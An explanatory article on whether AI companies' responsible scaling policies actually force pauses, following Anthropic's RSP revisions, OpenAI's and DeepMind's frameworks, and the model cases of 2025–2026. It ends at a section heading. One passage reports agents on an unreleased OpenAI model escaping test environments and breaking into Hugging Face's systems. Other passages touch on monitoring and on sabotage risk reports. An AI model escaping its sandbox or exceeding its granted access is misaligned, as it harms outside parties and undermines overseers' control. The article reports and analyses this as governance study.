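# Siméon Campos's 2023 prediction that responsible scaling policies would not reliably trigger pauses

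## What Campos argued in 2023 and what would count as a pause

A responsible scaling policy (RSP) is a set of rules that an AI company publishes for itself, specifying the safeguards it must have ready as its models gain dangerous abilities. In the industry, "scaling" means making AI systems more capable, whether with more computing power or better methods. If a model reaches a dangerous ability before the safeguards exist, the company promises to halt some part of its work until they do. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first such policy in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with their own, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) counts twelve companies with published frameworks of this kind.

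Siméon Campos founded SaferAI, a nonprofit based in France that works on AI risk management and governance, and is a technical expert at the standards bodies ISO/IEC and CEN-CENELEC. In October 2023 he criticised responsible scaling policies (RSPs) as weak commitments under a reassuring name. The prediction that RSPs would not reliably make a company pause follows from that criticism. This account of the prediction is based on his public comments to Holden Karnofsky, an early promoter of RSPs, and on SaferAI's later work.

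### How a responsible scaling policy works

The idea of responsible scaling policies came from ARC Evals, now called METR, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The group credits much of the design to the researcher Paul Christiano. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) lists five parts of a good policy. The company names its limits, meaning the observations that would show that further scaling is unsafe. It also states which protections it needs to contain the risk, describes the tests that will give early warning, commits to a response if a model passes the limits, and arranges for others to check that it keeps these commitments.

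METR gives the example of a language model that could help a would-be terrorist make a biological weapon by walking them through laboratory protocols. The developer would need restrictions tight enough that no user, inside or outside the company, could get such help, and security tight enough that nobody could steal the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and run it without the restrictions. A developer that lacked the restrictions would have to keep the model out of use, even by its own staff. If it lacked the security, it would have to lock up the weights as well as it could and build no further models with such abilities. "Pause" can therefore mean a halt to release, internal use or training, and a company can halt one while continuing the others.

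Anthropic (2023) turned the idea into company policy on 19 September 2023, and thanked Christiano and ARC Evals. It graded models by AI Safety Level (ASL), a scale loosely based on laboratory biosafety levels. Claude 2, its model at the time, was ASL-2. A model would count as ASL-3 if access to it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with what search engines and textbooks already allow, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks used to test for early signs that it could replicate itself. Anthropic used "catastrophic" to mean something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

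The company promised to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training effort that counts better methods as well as more hardware. It aimed to design the tests so that a model would trigger them at one-sixth of the effective compute at which it would become truly dangerous. A model that narrowly avoided triggering one test would therefore still be below the dangerous level at the next, when it would have at most four times as much effective compute.

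After an alarm, Anthropic would activate the security measures for the next level and continue training if those measures were ready. If they were not, it would stop training and investigate. If the investigation found that the test had been too sensitive, Anthropic would write a new one, amend the policy and resume training. If the model was close to the next level, training would stay stopped until the measures were in place. If the model had already passed that level, the company would lock down the weights and consider deleting them. Anthropic also committed to managing its finances so that it could afford a pause. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its statement on the British government's proposals, called the commitment to pause perhaps the most notable part of the policy.

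### How other industries manage risk

Campos compared responsible scaling policies with risk management in older industries. Under ISO 31000, the International Organization for Standardization's general guidance on the subject (*Risk management*, 2018), an organisation first defines its risk criteria. It then identifies the risks, analyses them, evaluates them against the criteria, treats the ones that are too large, and monitors and reports. The order matters because a company that decides what risk it will accept before it knows what its product can do has less room to conclude that whatever it has built is acceptable.

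ISO 31000 is only guidance, though. ISO does not certify anyone against it, and its definitions allow an organisation to express likelihood in words or numbers. The demand for a number comes from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the US Federal Aviation Administration, which allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, equivalent to 114,155 years of continuous flight by a single plane.

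Campos and colleagues' proposal for AI starts with a risk tolerance, which sets how likely a harm of a given severity may be per year. Experts model step by step how the harm could occur, and the company uses their work to derive pairs of thresholds from the tolerance. One threshold in each pair is for danger, such as a score on a test of hacking skill, and the other is for how well the safeguards work. Any two of tolerance, danger and safeguards determine the third. In an example the proposal labels fictional, if a model scores 60% on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, the company must maintain a certain level of security to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1%. A company that cannot reach the required level of safeguards must put development on hold.

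So SaferAI also wants an if-then rule that includes a pause, but it disagrees with the companies about how to set the "if" condition. Campos and colleagues reviewed the policies and found no company that had explicitly set a tolerance of this kind. They warned that without one, the risk can keep rising while the safeguards fall further behind.

In *Responsible Scaling*, a study for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues (2024) compared Anthropic's first policy with the risks that regulators elsewhere tolerate. For accidents with 1,000 or more deaths, the maximum tolerated chance ranged from 1 in 10,000 a year down to 1 in 10 billion. Anthropic's provisional threshold for ASL-4 was the point at which AI became the primary source of risk in a field such as biological weapons. Anderson-Samways and colleagues took this to mean that AI would add as much risk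 as all other sources together. Since one published estimate puts the existing chance of a bioweapons disaster on that scale above 1% a year, the threshold would be about a hundred times higher than the most lenient tolerance they found. Anything that made non-AI attacks more likely would also raise the amount of risk AI could add before reaching the threshold.

The comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic, because ASL-4 marks where stronger safeguards begin, and the risk remaining after them ought to be lower. But the complaint was that the policy contained no figure, so nobody could tell from it how much lower. The same study praised Anthropic's commitment to pause and urged other companies to copy it.

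### One model under both methods

A hypothetical case shows how the two approaches can lead to different results. All its numbers are invented except the tolerance, which is the most lenient one above, a 1 in 10,000 (0.01%) chance per year of an event that kills 1,000 people.

An imaginary company's RSP sets the capability threshold at 60 out of 100 points on a bioweapons test. Model A scores 45, so the company records it as below the threshold and releases it with its existing safeguards.

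A risk manager would begin with the people who might misuse the model. Suppose that 20 groups a year seriously try to make a weapon on this scale, that each has a 0.05% chance of success without AI, and that half of them get help from Model A. It is a mediocre tutor and lifts their chance only to 0.06%. The added risk is the number of groups, times the share that gets help, times the rise in each group's chance:

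20 × 0.5 × 0.0001 = 0.001, or 0.1% a year.

That is ten times the tolerance. The company would need further safeguards that stopped nine in ten of those groups from getting any help, or it would have to hold the model back. The same model was not flagged under the RSP.

Model B scores 70. The company keeps it on a well-guarded server, and the chance that any one group steals it is 1 in 200. A group that stole it would double its chance of success, from 0.05% to 0.1%. The added risk is 20 × 0.005 × 0.0005 = 0.00005, or 0.005% a year, which is half the tolerance. Yet the company must pause if one item on the RSP's list of required safeguards is missing.

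The methods give different results because a test score measures only the model, while the yearly probability also depends on how many people want to do harm, how many of them get access and what obstacles they face. A threshold of 60 points may correspond to a tolerable risk, but only if someone has worked out how scores relate to risk.

The difficulty of that work is the best argument for the RSP approach. If Model A raised each group's chance to 0.051% instead of 0.06%, the added risk would exactly meet the tolerance, and no practical experiment could tell those two figures apart. Campos and colleagues concede that current methods cannot rigorously show that a given set of safeguards keeps risk below a tolerance, and that the field lacks a detailed understanding of how the harms would unfold. A company with a stated tolerance could still fool itself with convenient guesses, but it would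 have to publish them or at least write them down, where others could challenge them.

### The exchange of October 2023

Karnofsky then worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and had spent months helping to get RSPs adopted. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest, through her, in both Anthropic and OpenAI. He put the chance of a world run by misaligned AI, or something about as bad, at between 10% and 90% if the technology arrived soon on its current course. He said that if everyone shared his views there would be a global pause backed by regulation, and he saw RSPs as a robustly good compromise with people who did not share them.

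Campos replied that the strong pushback against RSPs already made "robustly" the wrong word, and that people kept defending an idealised policy that nobody had specified. ARC Evals had described a framework that in theory allowed ambitious commitments, but the companies filled it with weaker ones. When critics attacked what a company had written, defenders could point to the merits of the framework, and the weak commitments escaped scrutiny.

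Campos expected defenders to say that this was only a "V1", a first version, and that ambition would rise over time. He asked for evidence of that happening within five years in any field or industry. The example he could think of was aviation, where it had taken decades and "crashes after crashes". He argued that anyone relying on large accidents to tighten the rules, or on a long wait before dangerous AI, should say so openly.

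His third objection was to the word "responsible". Several AI risk experts he had spoken to believed that ASL-3 systems carried a 1% risk of catastrophe. If they were right, he argued, a name that suggested the risks were under control would mislead policymakers, and "catastrophic scaling" would be more accurate. The figure is hearsay, and he gave no time period for it. But 1% is a hundred times the most lenient yearly tolerance in the worked example, so the name would still be misleading even if the experts had overestimated the risk by a wide margin.

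Karnofsky answered that he had meant compromise with people who wanted less caution, because progress seemed likely there. He stood by the V1 defence, saying that industry-wide standards often take years to revise, but individual companies usually update their own policies faster and more often. That is probably true, but it does not fully answer Campos's doubt that the policies would get stricter, because a company that can rewrite its rules quickly can also loosen them quickly.

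Christiano conceded more. He did not consider voluntary policies a substitute for regulation, agreed that one could reasonably object to calling a 1% risk of extinction "responsible", and allowed that the name might be wrong. But he thought that a very good RSP could cut the risk perhaps tenfold, and that even Anthropic's preliminary one made a pause more likely if safeguards came late. ARC Evals (now METR) also edited its explanation on 26 October 2023 to say that it did not intend RSPs as a replacement for regulation, "now or in the future".

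Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the company's policy, made the most direct case for RSPs as a way of pausing, calling them "pauses done right". He argued that anyone who wants a pause must have some condition in mind for ending it, and should campaign to have that condition written into the policies. Those who wanted a full stop could ask for thresholds that were practically impossible to meet. In his view, calling for a pause without such detail gave companies and governments nothing to act on. Other commenters objected that the condition they cared about, a much better scientific understanding of how to build safe AI, could not yet be turned into a test. Hubinger accepted that tests of a model's safety, as opposed to its abilities, did not exist, and said his hopes depended on someone inventing them.

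Participants in the same debate disagreed about what should count as a pause. Critics of Anthropic's policy pointed out that its conditions for training at ASL-3 were mostly a checklist of security measures, which the company could complete whenever it chose. They said a real pause would require Anthropic to want to continue and be unable to, and they could not picture that happening. A defender replied that there would be a pause if the model was ready before the security measures were, because Anthropic had committed to wait for them. He thought there was a reasonable chance of this, and another participant opened a prediction market on it. One commenter summed up the policy as a promise to take the precautions Anthropic thought sensible and to pause when it thought that was a good idea.

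### How to test the prediction

Campos gave no date or probability for a failure to pause in either his comments to Karnofsky or the 2025 paper. He mentioned five years as part of a challenge to find a precedent, not as a deadline. The prediction therefore cannot be scored like a bet.

The absence of pauses doesn't prove Campos right either. Christiano said explicitly that the aim of a good RSP is to avoid ever needing a pause. If a company always finishes its safeguards in time, its policy has worked even though it never pauses. The prediction is tested when a model reaches or nears a threshold and the safeguards are late or in doubt. It is evidence against Campos if the company then pauses because its policy requires it to, and evidence for him if the company continues, moves the threshold, or removes its promise to pause.

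Such cases raise four questions, and the evidence since 2023 bears on each. The first is whether the text still contains a binding trigger, a condition that obliges the company to stop whether or not its leaders want to. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay on the 2026 revision, points out that Anthropic always kept the power to revise its policy. A trigger can therefore bind the company only until the next version.

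A pause could mean stopping training, internal use or release. A company that withholds a model from customers while its own engineers use it every day has paused only its release.

A policy-triggered pause requires a written condition, a finding that a model met it, and a halt that resulted from that finding. Leaders can also delay a model without such a trigger, whether out of caution, for commercial reasons or under government pressure. Such a delay may do as much good, but different leaders, or the same leaders with a rival close behind, might choose differently.

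Under its first policy, Anthropic itself ran the tests, decided whether an alarm was false and, if it was, wrote the replacement test. Its board had to approve changes to the policy after consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a governance body Anthropic had set up. Anderson-Samways and colleagues wanted outsiders to verify individual test results from ASL-3 onwards, the first level at which a wrong result would let a company skip a promised pause.

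## How the written commitments to pause have changed

In its first policy, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment" of new models whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow the matching safety procedures. Because of the "and/or", Anthropic could have complied with that sentence by withholding a dangerous model from customers while training a stronger one. A separate rule partly prevented this by requiring training to stop while security measures were late. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, summarises the promise as one to pause development and deployment, which is slightly stronger than Anthropic's wording.

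The 2023 policy also allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions substantially, after consulting governments, if a clearly bad actor such as a rogue state was scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

### Versions 2.0 to 2.2

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in October 2024, kept the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards but changed most of the rules for deciding when new safeguards were due. Early signs of self-replication no longer automatically made a model ASL-3. Anthropic had concluded that such abilities, at the level it first set, did not call for ASL-3 protection, so it turned that threshold into a "checkpoint" at which it would test the model further and prepare safeguards faster.

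Anthropic kept its commitment to run tests after each fourfold increase in compute but lengthened the alternative time limit from three months to six. It dropped the sixfold safety margin in its tests, saying that the science could not yet support a precise figure. Its board also stopped approving the tests in advance, because the best ones changed too often.

One change made the policy stricter. Anthropic now had to make the case that a model was far enough below each threshold, and if it could not, it would treat the model as having crossed it. Doubt was therefore a reason for more safeguards. But the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decided whether the case was good enough.

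At the same time, Anthropic published a list of its own lapses under version 1. It had finished one round of tests three days late. It had replaced some autonomy tests without amending the policy, although an ambiguous passage arguably required an amendment. Some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step, and the tests in one domain were not designed around the sixfold margin. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, which seems fair. But for three of the four, its remedy included relaxing or clarifying the rule it had missed. Campos had worried about changes in this direction, though a three-day delay is weak evidence for his view, and better tests twice a year may be more useful than rushed ones every quarter.

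Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025), which took effect on 31 March, added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state build weapons. It also split the threshold for automated AI research into AI R&D-4, the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, and the higher AI R&D-5, the ability to accelerate AI progress dramatically.

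In the same update, Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it developed models at the current one. It explained that models do not gain dangerous abilities in neat groups. It promised instead to review the whole list of thresholds at each upgrade, and to describe the safeguards for a threshold before it trained or deployed a model that reached it. This allows Anthropic to write the requirements shortly before it has to meet them, when it knows best how burdensome strict ones would be.

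Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) came into force on 14 May 2025, eight days before the company activated ASL-3 for the first time. Until then, ASL-3 security had to stop all insiders except "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 excluded every insider who has standing access to the systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access, so the standard no longer covered the employees best placed to steal a model.

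Anthropic reasoned that the main danger at this level came from many people using an unguarded model, and that a widely shared method of bypassing the safeguards would cause this more easily than a theft would. It did not say that it was unable to meet the older standard. Still, the company narrowed a requirement about a week before it had to meet it, and a policy cannot force a pause over a safeguard it no longer requires.

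Version 2.2 contained a clear trigger for stopping. If a model needed ASL-3 protection that was not ready, Anthropic could use interim measures that gave the same assurance, such as storing the weights on an isolated network. If those failed, it would withdraw the model from use or delete the weights. It would also monitor new models during training and pause if one became as capable as the model it could not yet secure. It could resume once it met the security standard, even if the safeguards against misuse were unfinished. Anthropic expected the harsher steps to be rare.

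The competitor exception was in a footnote. Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards and in a way that seriously endangered the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own models, and invest heavily in persuading the US government to regulate. The exception was broader than in 2023, because a careless rival could now trigger it without being a rogue state or threatening imminent catastrophe.

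### Version 3.0: company plans and industry recommendations

Anthropic rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) acknowledges that earlier versions committed the company to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other developers did. The company withdrew that commitment, arguing that if one developer stopped while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It added that this situation had "not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for.

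For each of four dangerous capabilities, the new policy lists the measures Anthropic plans to take regardless of what its rivals do and those it thinks the whole industry would have to take to keep catastrophic risk low. The two sets are nearly the same for models that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. For these models, Anthropic will maintain its ASL-3 protections and expects to meet the industry standard.

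Anthropic's recommendations for the industry and its own plan are much further apart for models that could automate AI research. The recommended industry standard is a strong argument that neither a team backed by a leading state nor any insider, including the chief executive, could cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model. Anthropic itself plans ambitious security research, central records of all critical development work, systematic tests of its models' behaviour, and better internal attempts to break its safeguards. It could complete all of these projects without meeting the standard it recommends.

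Anthropic replaced the old obligation with duties to disclose. It must publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals it describes as public targets rather than "hard commitments". It must also publish a Risk Report every three to six months explaining whether the benefits of its models justify their risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each report. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on how little risk Anthropic adds to what rivals already create, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve it. Outsiders learn more from these disclosures than from the summaries published under version 2.2, but Anthropic is not obliged to stop if a report shows a high risk.

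Anthropic gave three reasons for the change:

- **Ambiguous thresholds.** Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. A large laboratory trial gave unclear results, and such trials took so long that stronger models were available before they ended.
- **Slow government.** Anthropic had hoped that models crossing the thresholds would prompt official action, but policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth.
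- **Safeguards beyond any one company.** Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from national security agencies.

Ambiguity alone did not require Anthropic to give up its promise, since version 2 already had a rule for doubtful cases. Anthropic complained that its own uncertainty was a weak argument for persuading anyone else. The third reason is much stronger, because a company that promises to wait for security it cannot build has promised to stop indefinitely while its rivals continue. Anthropic said that it could have defined the higher levels so that compliance was easy, but that this would have betrayed the spirit of the policy. Openly withdrawing a promise is more honest than weakening it in that way, but in either case no rule now requires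 the company to stop.

### When Anthropic still promises to delay

An appendix to version 3.0 sets out three scenarios involving competitors, and Anthropic promises to delay in two of them. Both promises depend on a "highly capable" model, which the company defines as one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into a single year.

The scenario called "Anthropic in the lead" applies only if Anthropic has built such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. Anthropic must then delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The evidence about competitors would have to cover what they are training in private and how soon they will finish, which they have good reason to hide.

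The scenario "Competitors have strong safety measures" applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or close to having one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. That evidence would be detailed safety arguments from all of them, perhaps checked by outside reviewers, so the scenario would not apply if even one developer published nothing. If it does apply, Anthropic must match or exceed the competitors' overall level of protection, and delay until it does.

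The last scenario, "General upleveling", arises when a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost. Anthropic promises a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily a delay.

The two scenarios in which Anthropic promises a delay leave a large gap between them. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and one rival with weak safeguards is three months behind, Anthropic has not committed to a delay, because it is not clearly in the lead and its competitors are not all safe. Critics of the industry most expect companies to cut corners in a close race like this.

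The burden of proof has also moved. Version 2.2 required Anthropic to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was below it. Under the appendix, Anthropic has no duty to delay unless it can show that a scenario applies. It concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether one does and will have to use its best judgement.

### Versions 3.1 to 3.4

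Readers of version 3.0 asked whether Anthropic could still pause outside these scenarios. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), effective 2 April, Anthropic answered that it could and "would strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. It called this a clarification, since it had always been free to pause. A company doesn't need a policy to do that, so the addition describes Anthropic's intentions but doesn't set a condition that would require a pause.

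Version 3.1 also redefined the threshold for automated research. Anthropic would consider it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI was plausibly responsible for doubling the overall rate of AI progress. Doubling means fitting two years' progress into one, so if effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, it would have to grow 81-fold (9 × 9). Making researchers twice as productive would not count, because that would not necessarily double the rate of progress.

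Version 3.2, of 29 April, strengthened oversight by giving the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. Version 3.3, of 26 May, changed the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. A model previously reached it if it could significantly help a capable team, but must now be able to substitute for one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. The new threshold is more precise and looks harder to reach.

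Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective 8 July, also raised the threshold for automated research. Progress must now be twice as fast as both the rate expected without AI's help and the fastest sustained rate that Anthropic observed before AI contributed much. The threshold would not be met if AI tools greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it enough to keep the overall pace level. Anthropic wanted to capture the start of runaway self-improvement, and admitted that this had "proven difficult to operationalize". The same version guaranteed access to the fully unredacted Risk Reports to at least 200 employees, rather than to all staff with regular clearance, and required Anthropic to disclose in general terms when it redacts the public version.

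Four months later Anthropic announced that it had met the research threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a securities filing of 10 November in which the company based this finding on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on its current models. The day before, Anthropic had written, while expressing uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The statements are compatible because the first concerns the company's direction and the second a single model.

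Under version 2.2, a model able to produce a similar acceleration, observed or projected, would have reached AI R&D-5, though the two versions' definitions differ in detail. Anthropic would then have needed at least ASL-4 security, which had to protect the weights from state-level attackers. Without it, Anthropic would have had to stop, use the competitor exception or amend the policy. Under version 3.4, the finding leads to a delay only if one of the competitor scenarios also applies.

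In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which called for laws to slow frontier AI development and described steps the company was already taking voluntarily. He hoped to "formalize" these steps over time. He still considered a general pause infeasible and undesirable, but said Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely, a condition that depends entirely on what the company's leaders believe.

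### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

The press treated version 3.0 as a retreat. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, as telling *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Karnofsky, who had since joined Anthropic, defended the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writing for himself, not the company. He pointed to the company's power to revise the policy and its long-standing warning that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He acknowledged that it had been easy to get the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast".

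Hubinger argued that the theory behind RSPs had depended on regulation. On this view, the voluntary promise was meant to help bring about a rule for everyone, and no company could be expected to keep the promise alone forever. Anthropic's own account partly supports him. The company wrote in 2026 that it had originally expected some of the later safeguards to be difficult or impossible without governments.

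Critics who had taken the policy as binding were not persuaded. One conceded that an earlier explanation of if-then commitments did not explicitly promise a unilateral pause. But under its wording, a developer would delay if the safeguards were not ready, and he thought it would be strange to assume an unstated exemption for when rivals were not delaying.

Anthropic had reserved the right to amend its policy, so removing the general commitment to pause broke no procedural rule. But it had also introduced version 2.2 as "a public commitment" not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and wrote that it believed the required safeguards were "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning". People had reason to rely on those words in 2025. Anthropic did not use the competitor exception, which would have required it to identify a reckless rival and campaign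 for regulation. Instead, it removed the general commitment in advance, to prepare for a dilemma that it said had not yet occurred. This supports Campos's prediction, whether or not it counts as breaking a promise.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework went further than Anthropic's version 3 in one respect, since it could require a pause in training regardless of how far ahead the company was. The April 2025 edition tracked biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement capabilities, and graded dangerous ones High or Critical. A High model needed adequate safeguards before release. A Critical model, one that could create an unprecedented kind of severe threat, also needed them during development. OpenAI had not yet specified what safeguards would be adequate for a Critical model, and committed to halt further development if a model reached that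 level before it had.

OpenAI had its own competitor exception, however. It could lower its requirements in an area if it rigorously confirmed that another developer had released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It would have to judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce it publicly, and remain more protective than the other developer. These conditions are tighter than those in Anthropic's version 2.2, though OpenAI would judge for itself whether it had met them. It could also end its commitment to halt by specifying a standard it could meet. This wording predates the rewrite of the framework that OpenAI announced in August 2026.

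Google DeepMind never promised as much. In its first Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, it said it would put deployment or development on hold, or adopt additional protocols such as more precise tests, if a model reached a warning threshold before the safeguards were ready. By February 2025, the framework instead called for a response plan that "may" involve a hold. The company also recommended some safeguards for the whole industry and warned that it might not adopt them unless others did. Anthropic took a similar position a year later. In September 2025, Google DeepMind extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research, a danger that a rule about public releases would miss.

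## What the companies did when their models neared the limits

Between May 2025 and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI took unusual precautions with powerful new models on six occasions. A company stopped work and cited a limit in its written policy as the reason only once, when OpenAI did so with Astra in August 2026.

### ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4, May 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 and used its ASL-3 safeguards for the first time. Unlike with earlier models, it could not rule out that Opus 4 could give real help to someone with basic technical training who wanted to make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It had not established that the model could do this, but its policy required it to treat a model as having crossed the threshold when in doubt. Anthropic called its use of the safeguards precautionary and provisional.

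Anthropic did not pause. Its policy required a halt only if a model needed safeguards that were not ready, and the company declared the safeguards ready on the day it released the model. It had published non-binding plans for them seven months earlier, in October 2024. It intended to vary access according to who the user was, run classifiers (smaller models that screen text) on questions and answers in real time, analyse conversations more slowly afterwards, and patch newly discovered ways around the safeguards. The company therefore knew roughly what it would need and had time to build it, which is how Christiano said a good policy should work.

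The security half of ASL-3 is harder to judge because Anthropic had narrowed that standard eight days earlier, and outsiders cannot tell whether it would otherwise have had to pause.

### Claude Opus 4.6 and the research threshold, February 2026

Nine months later Anthropic had the same kind of doubt about whether a model could automate AI research. It determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not reach AI R&D-4, the threshold for automating entry-level research, but added that ruling out that capability with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it would like.

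If a model crossed this threshold, the policy required Anthropic to write an "affirmative case" that identified the most pressing risks of the model pursuing goals its developers did not intend and explained what the company had done about them. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. It published the one for Opus 4.6 on 10 February 2026.

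So Anthropic did much of what its policy required for a model that had crossed AI R&D-4, while maintaining that this model had not. The distinction made little practical difference this time, because the threshold required ASL-3 security, which the company already had, and a document that it was already writing. The same doubt about the next threshold, AI R&D-5, would have required security that could keep out state-level attackers. Anthropic never had to apply the old rule to AI R&D-5, because it replaced the policy two weeks after publishing the report.

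### The limited release of Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model strikingly good at finding and exploiting security flaws in software. The company decided against a general release and gave selected organisations access so they could find and fix flaws in important software. It set no date for wider access, saying it first wanted better safeguards for models this capable.

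The RSP did not require Anthropic to hold back the model. According to the model's system card, the safety document that accompanies a release, the decision did not stem from the policy. The policy could not easily have required it, since hacking was not among the four dangerous capabilities in version 3. Anthropic's leaders deserve credit for holding back a valuable product on their own judgement, but their policy had no rule for the danger that worried them most that spring. The restriction applied only to release, so Anthropic's own staff could go on using the model.

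### What OpenAI stopped in the summer of 2026

OpenAI's framework did cover hacking, with Critical as the highest level. An accident halted some of the company's work before any model reached that level. Agents running on an unreleased OpenAI model, which was not Astra, were taking a hacking test when they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*, counted at least three escapes from OpenAI's test environments in three weeks.

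According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company responded by immediately stopping frontier models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It restored a restricted way of running code fairly quickly, then reviewed the remaining workloads one at a time. For two weeks, it also halted reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards for success) on its latest models intended for release. This halt followed the Hugging Face incident and included some of Astra's training, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Smaller-scale work then continued under tighter controls.

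The policy became relevant on the night of 6 August, when OpenAI concluded from several days of tests that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra. The next day it published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), which announced stricter security for the model, including isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, and stronger protection for the weights. OpenAI paused internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements but allowed those that did to continue.

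By 18 August, some of Astra's training and testing met the requirements, but OpenAI said "a significant number of workloads" were still paused. It was moving safety and alignment work to the new environments first. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run, for future versions of Astra, was also on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller runs. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, but on 1 September it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

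OpenAI never stopped all work on Astra under the policy. It stopped only the parts it had not yet secured, for periods that varied by workload. The only halt it gave a definite length was the two weeks without reinforcement learning, which followed an accident, not a threshold finding.

### What the Preparedness Framework required

Under the April 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model has Critical hacking ability if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real-world systems, without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI promises that if it finds either ability, it will "halt further development" until it has specified a standard for the safeguards.

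Read strictly, this required OpenAI to stop all development of Astra in the meantime, which it did not do. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on that edition, had pointed out that OpenAI had not yet worked out its response to Critical models. OpenAI had written that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. It announced a rewrite on 18 August 2026, eleven days after the first notice about Astra. By then, models were "approaching or reaching" the critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

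OpenAI can reasonably argue that the standard for safeguards existed by the time its duty to halt applied. In early August it had neither ruled out nor confirmed that the model was at the Critical level. For a model that is only forecast to reach that level, the framework calls for additional safeguards during development and does not mention a halt. When OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September, it also said that such a model needed safeguards to prevent malicious users from carrying out serious attacks, and to detect and contain harmful actions that the model took on its own initiative.

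The weakness of this defence is that OpenAI used a single post to confirm the rating, describe the safeguards and declare them sufficient for release. A duty to halt until a standard exists does little to constrain a company that can write the standard and meet it on the day the duty begins.

Even so, the partial pause of 7 August qualifies as policy-triggered, because some work stopped as a result of a written condition and a finding about a particular model. Axios's *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown as required by the framework, and quoted a White House official who said OpenAI had informed the government voluntarily. OpenAI's notices did not invoke its competitor exception. The pause is the best single piece of evidence against Campos's prediction. Axios and Constantin thought it might be the first case of its kind at a leading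 AI company.

OpenAI wrote that the work also brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated that monitoring alone added roughly 20% to the computing power used by the monitored models. When a monitor raised a top-priority alert, staff were expected to pause the activity unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

### How OpenAI decided to release Astra

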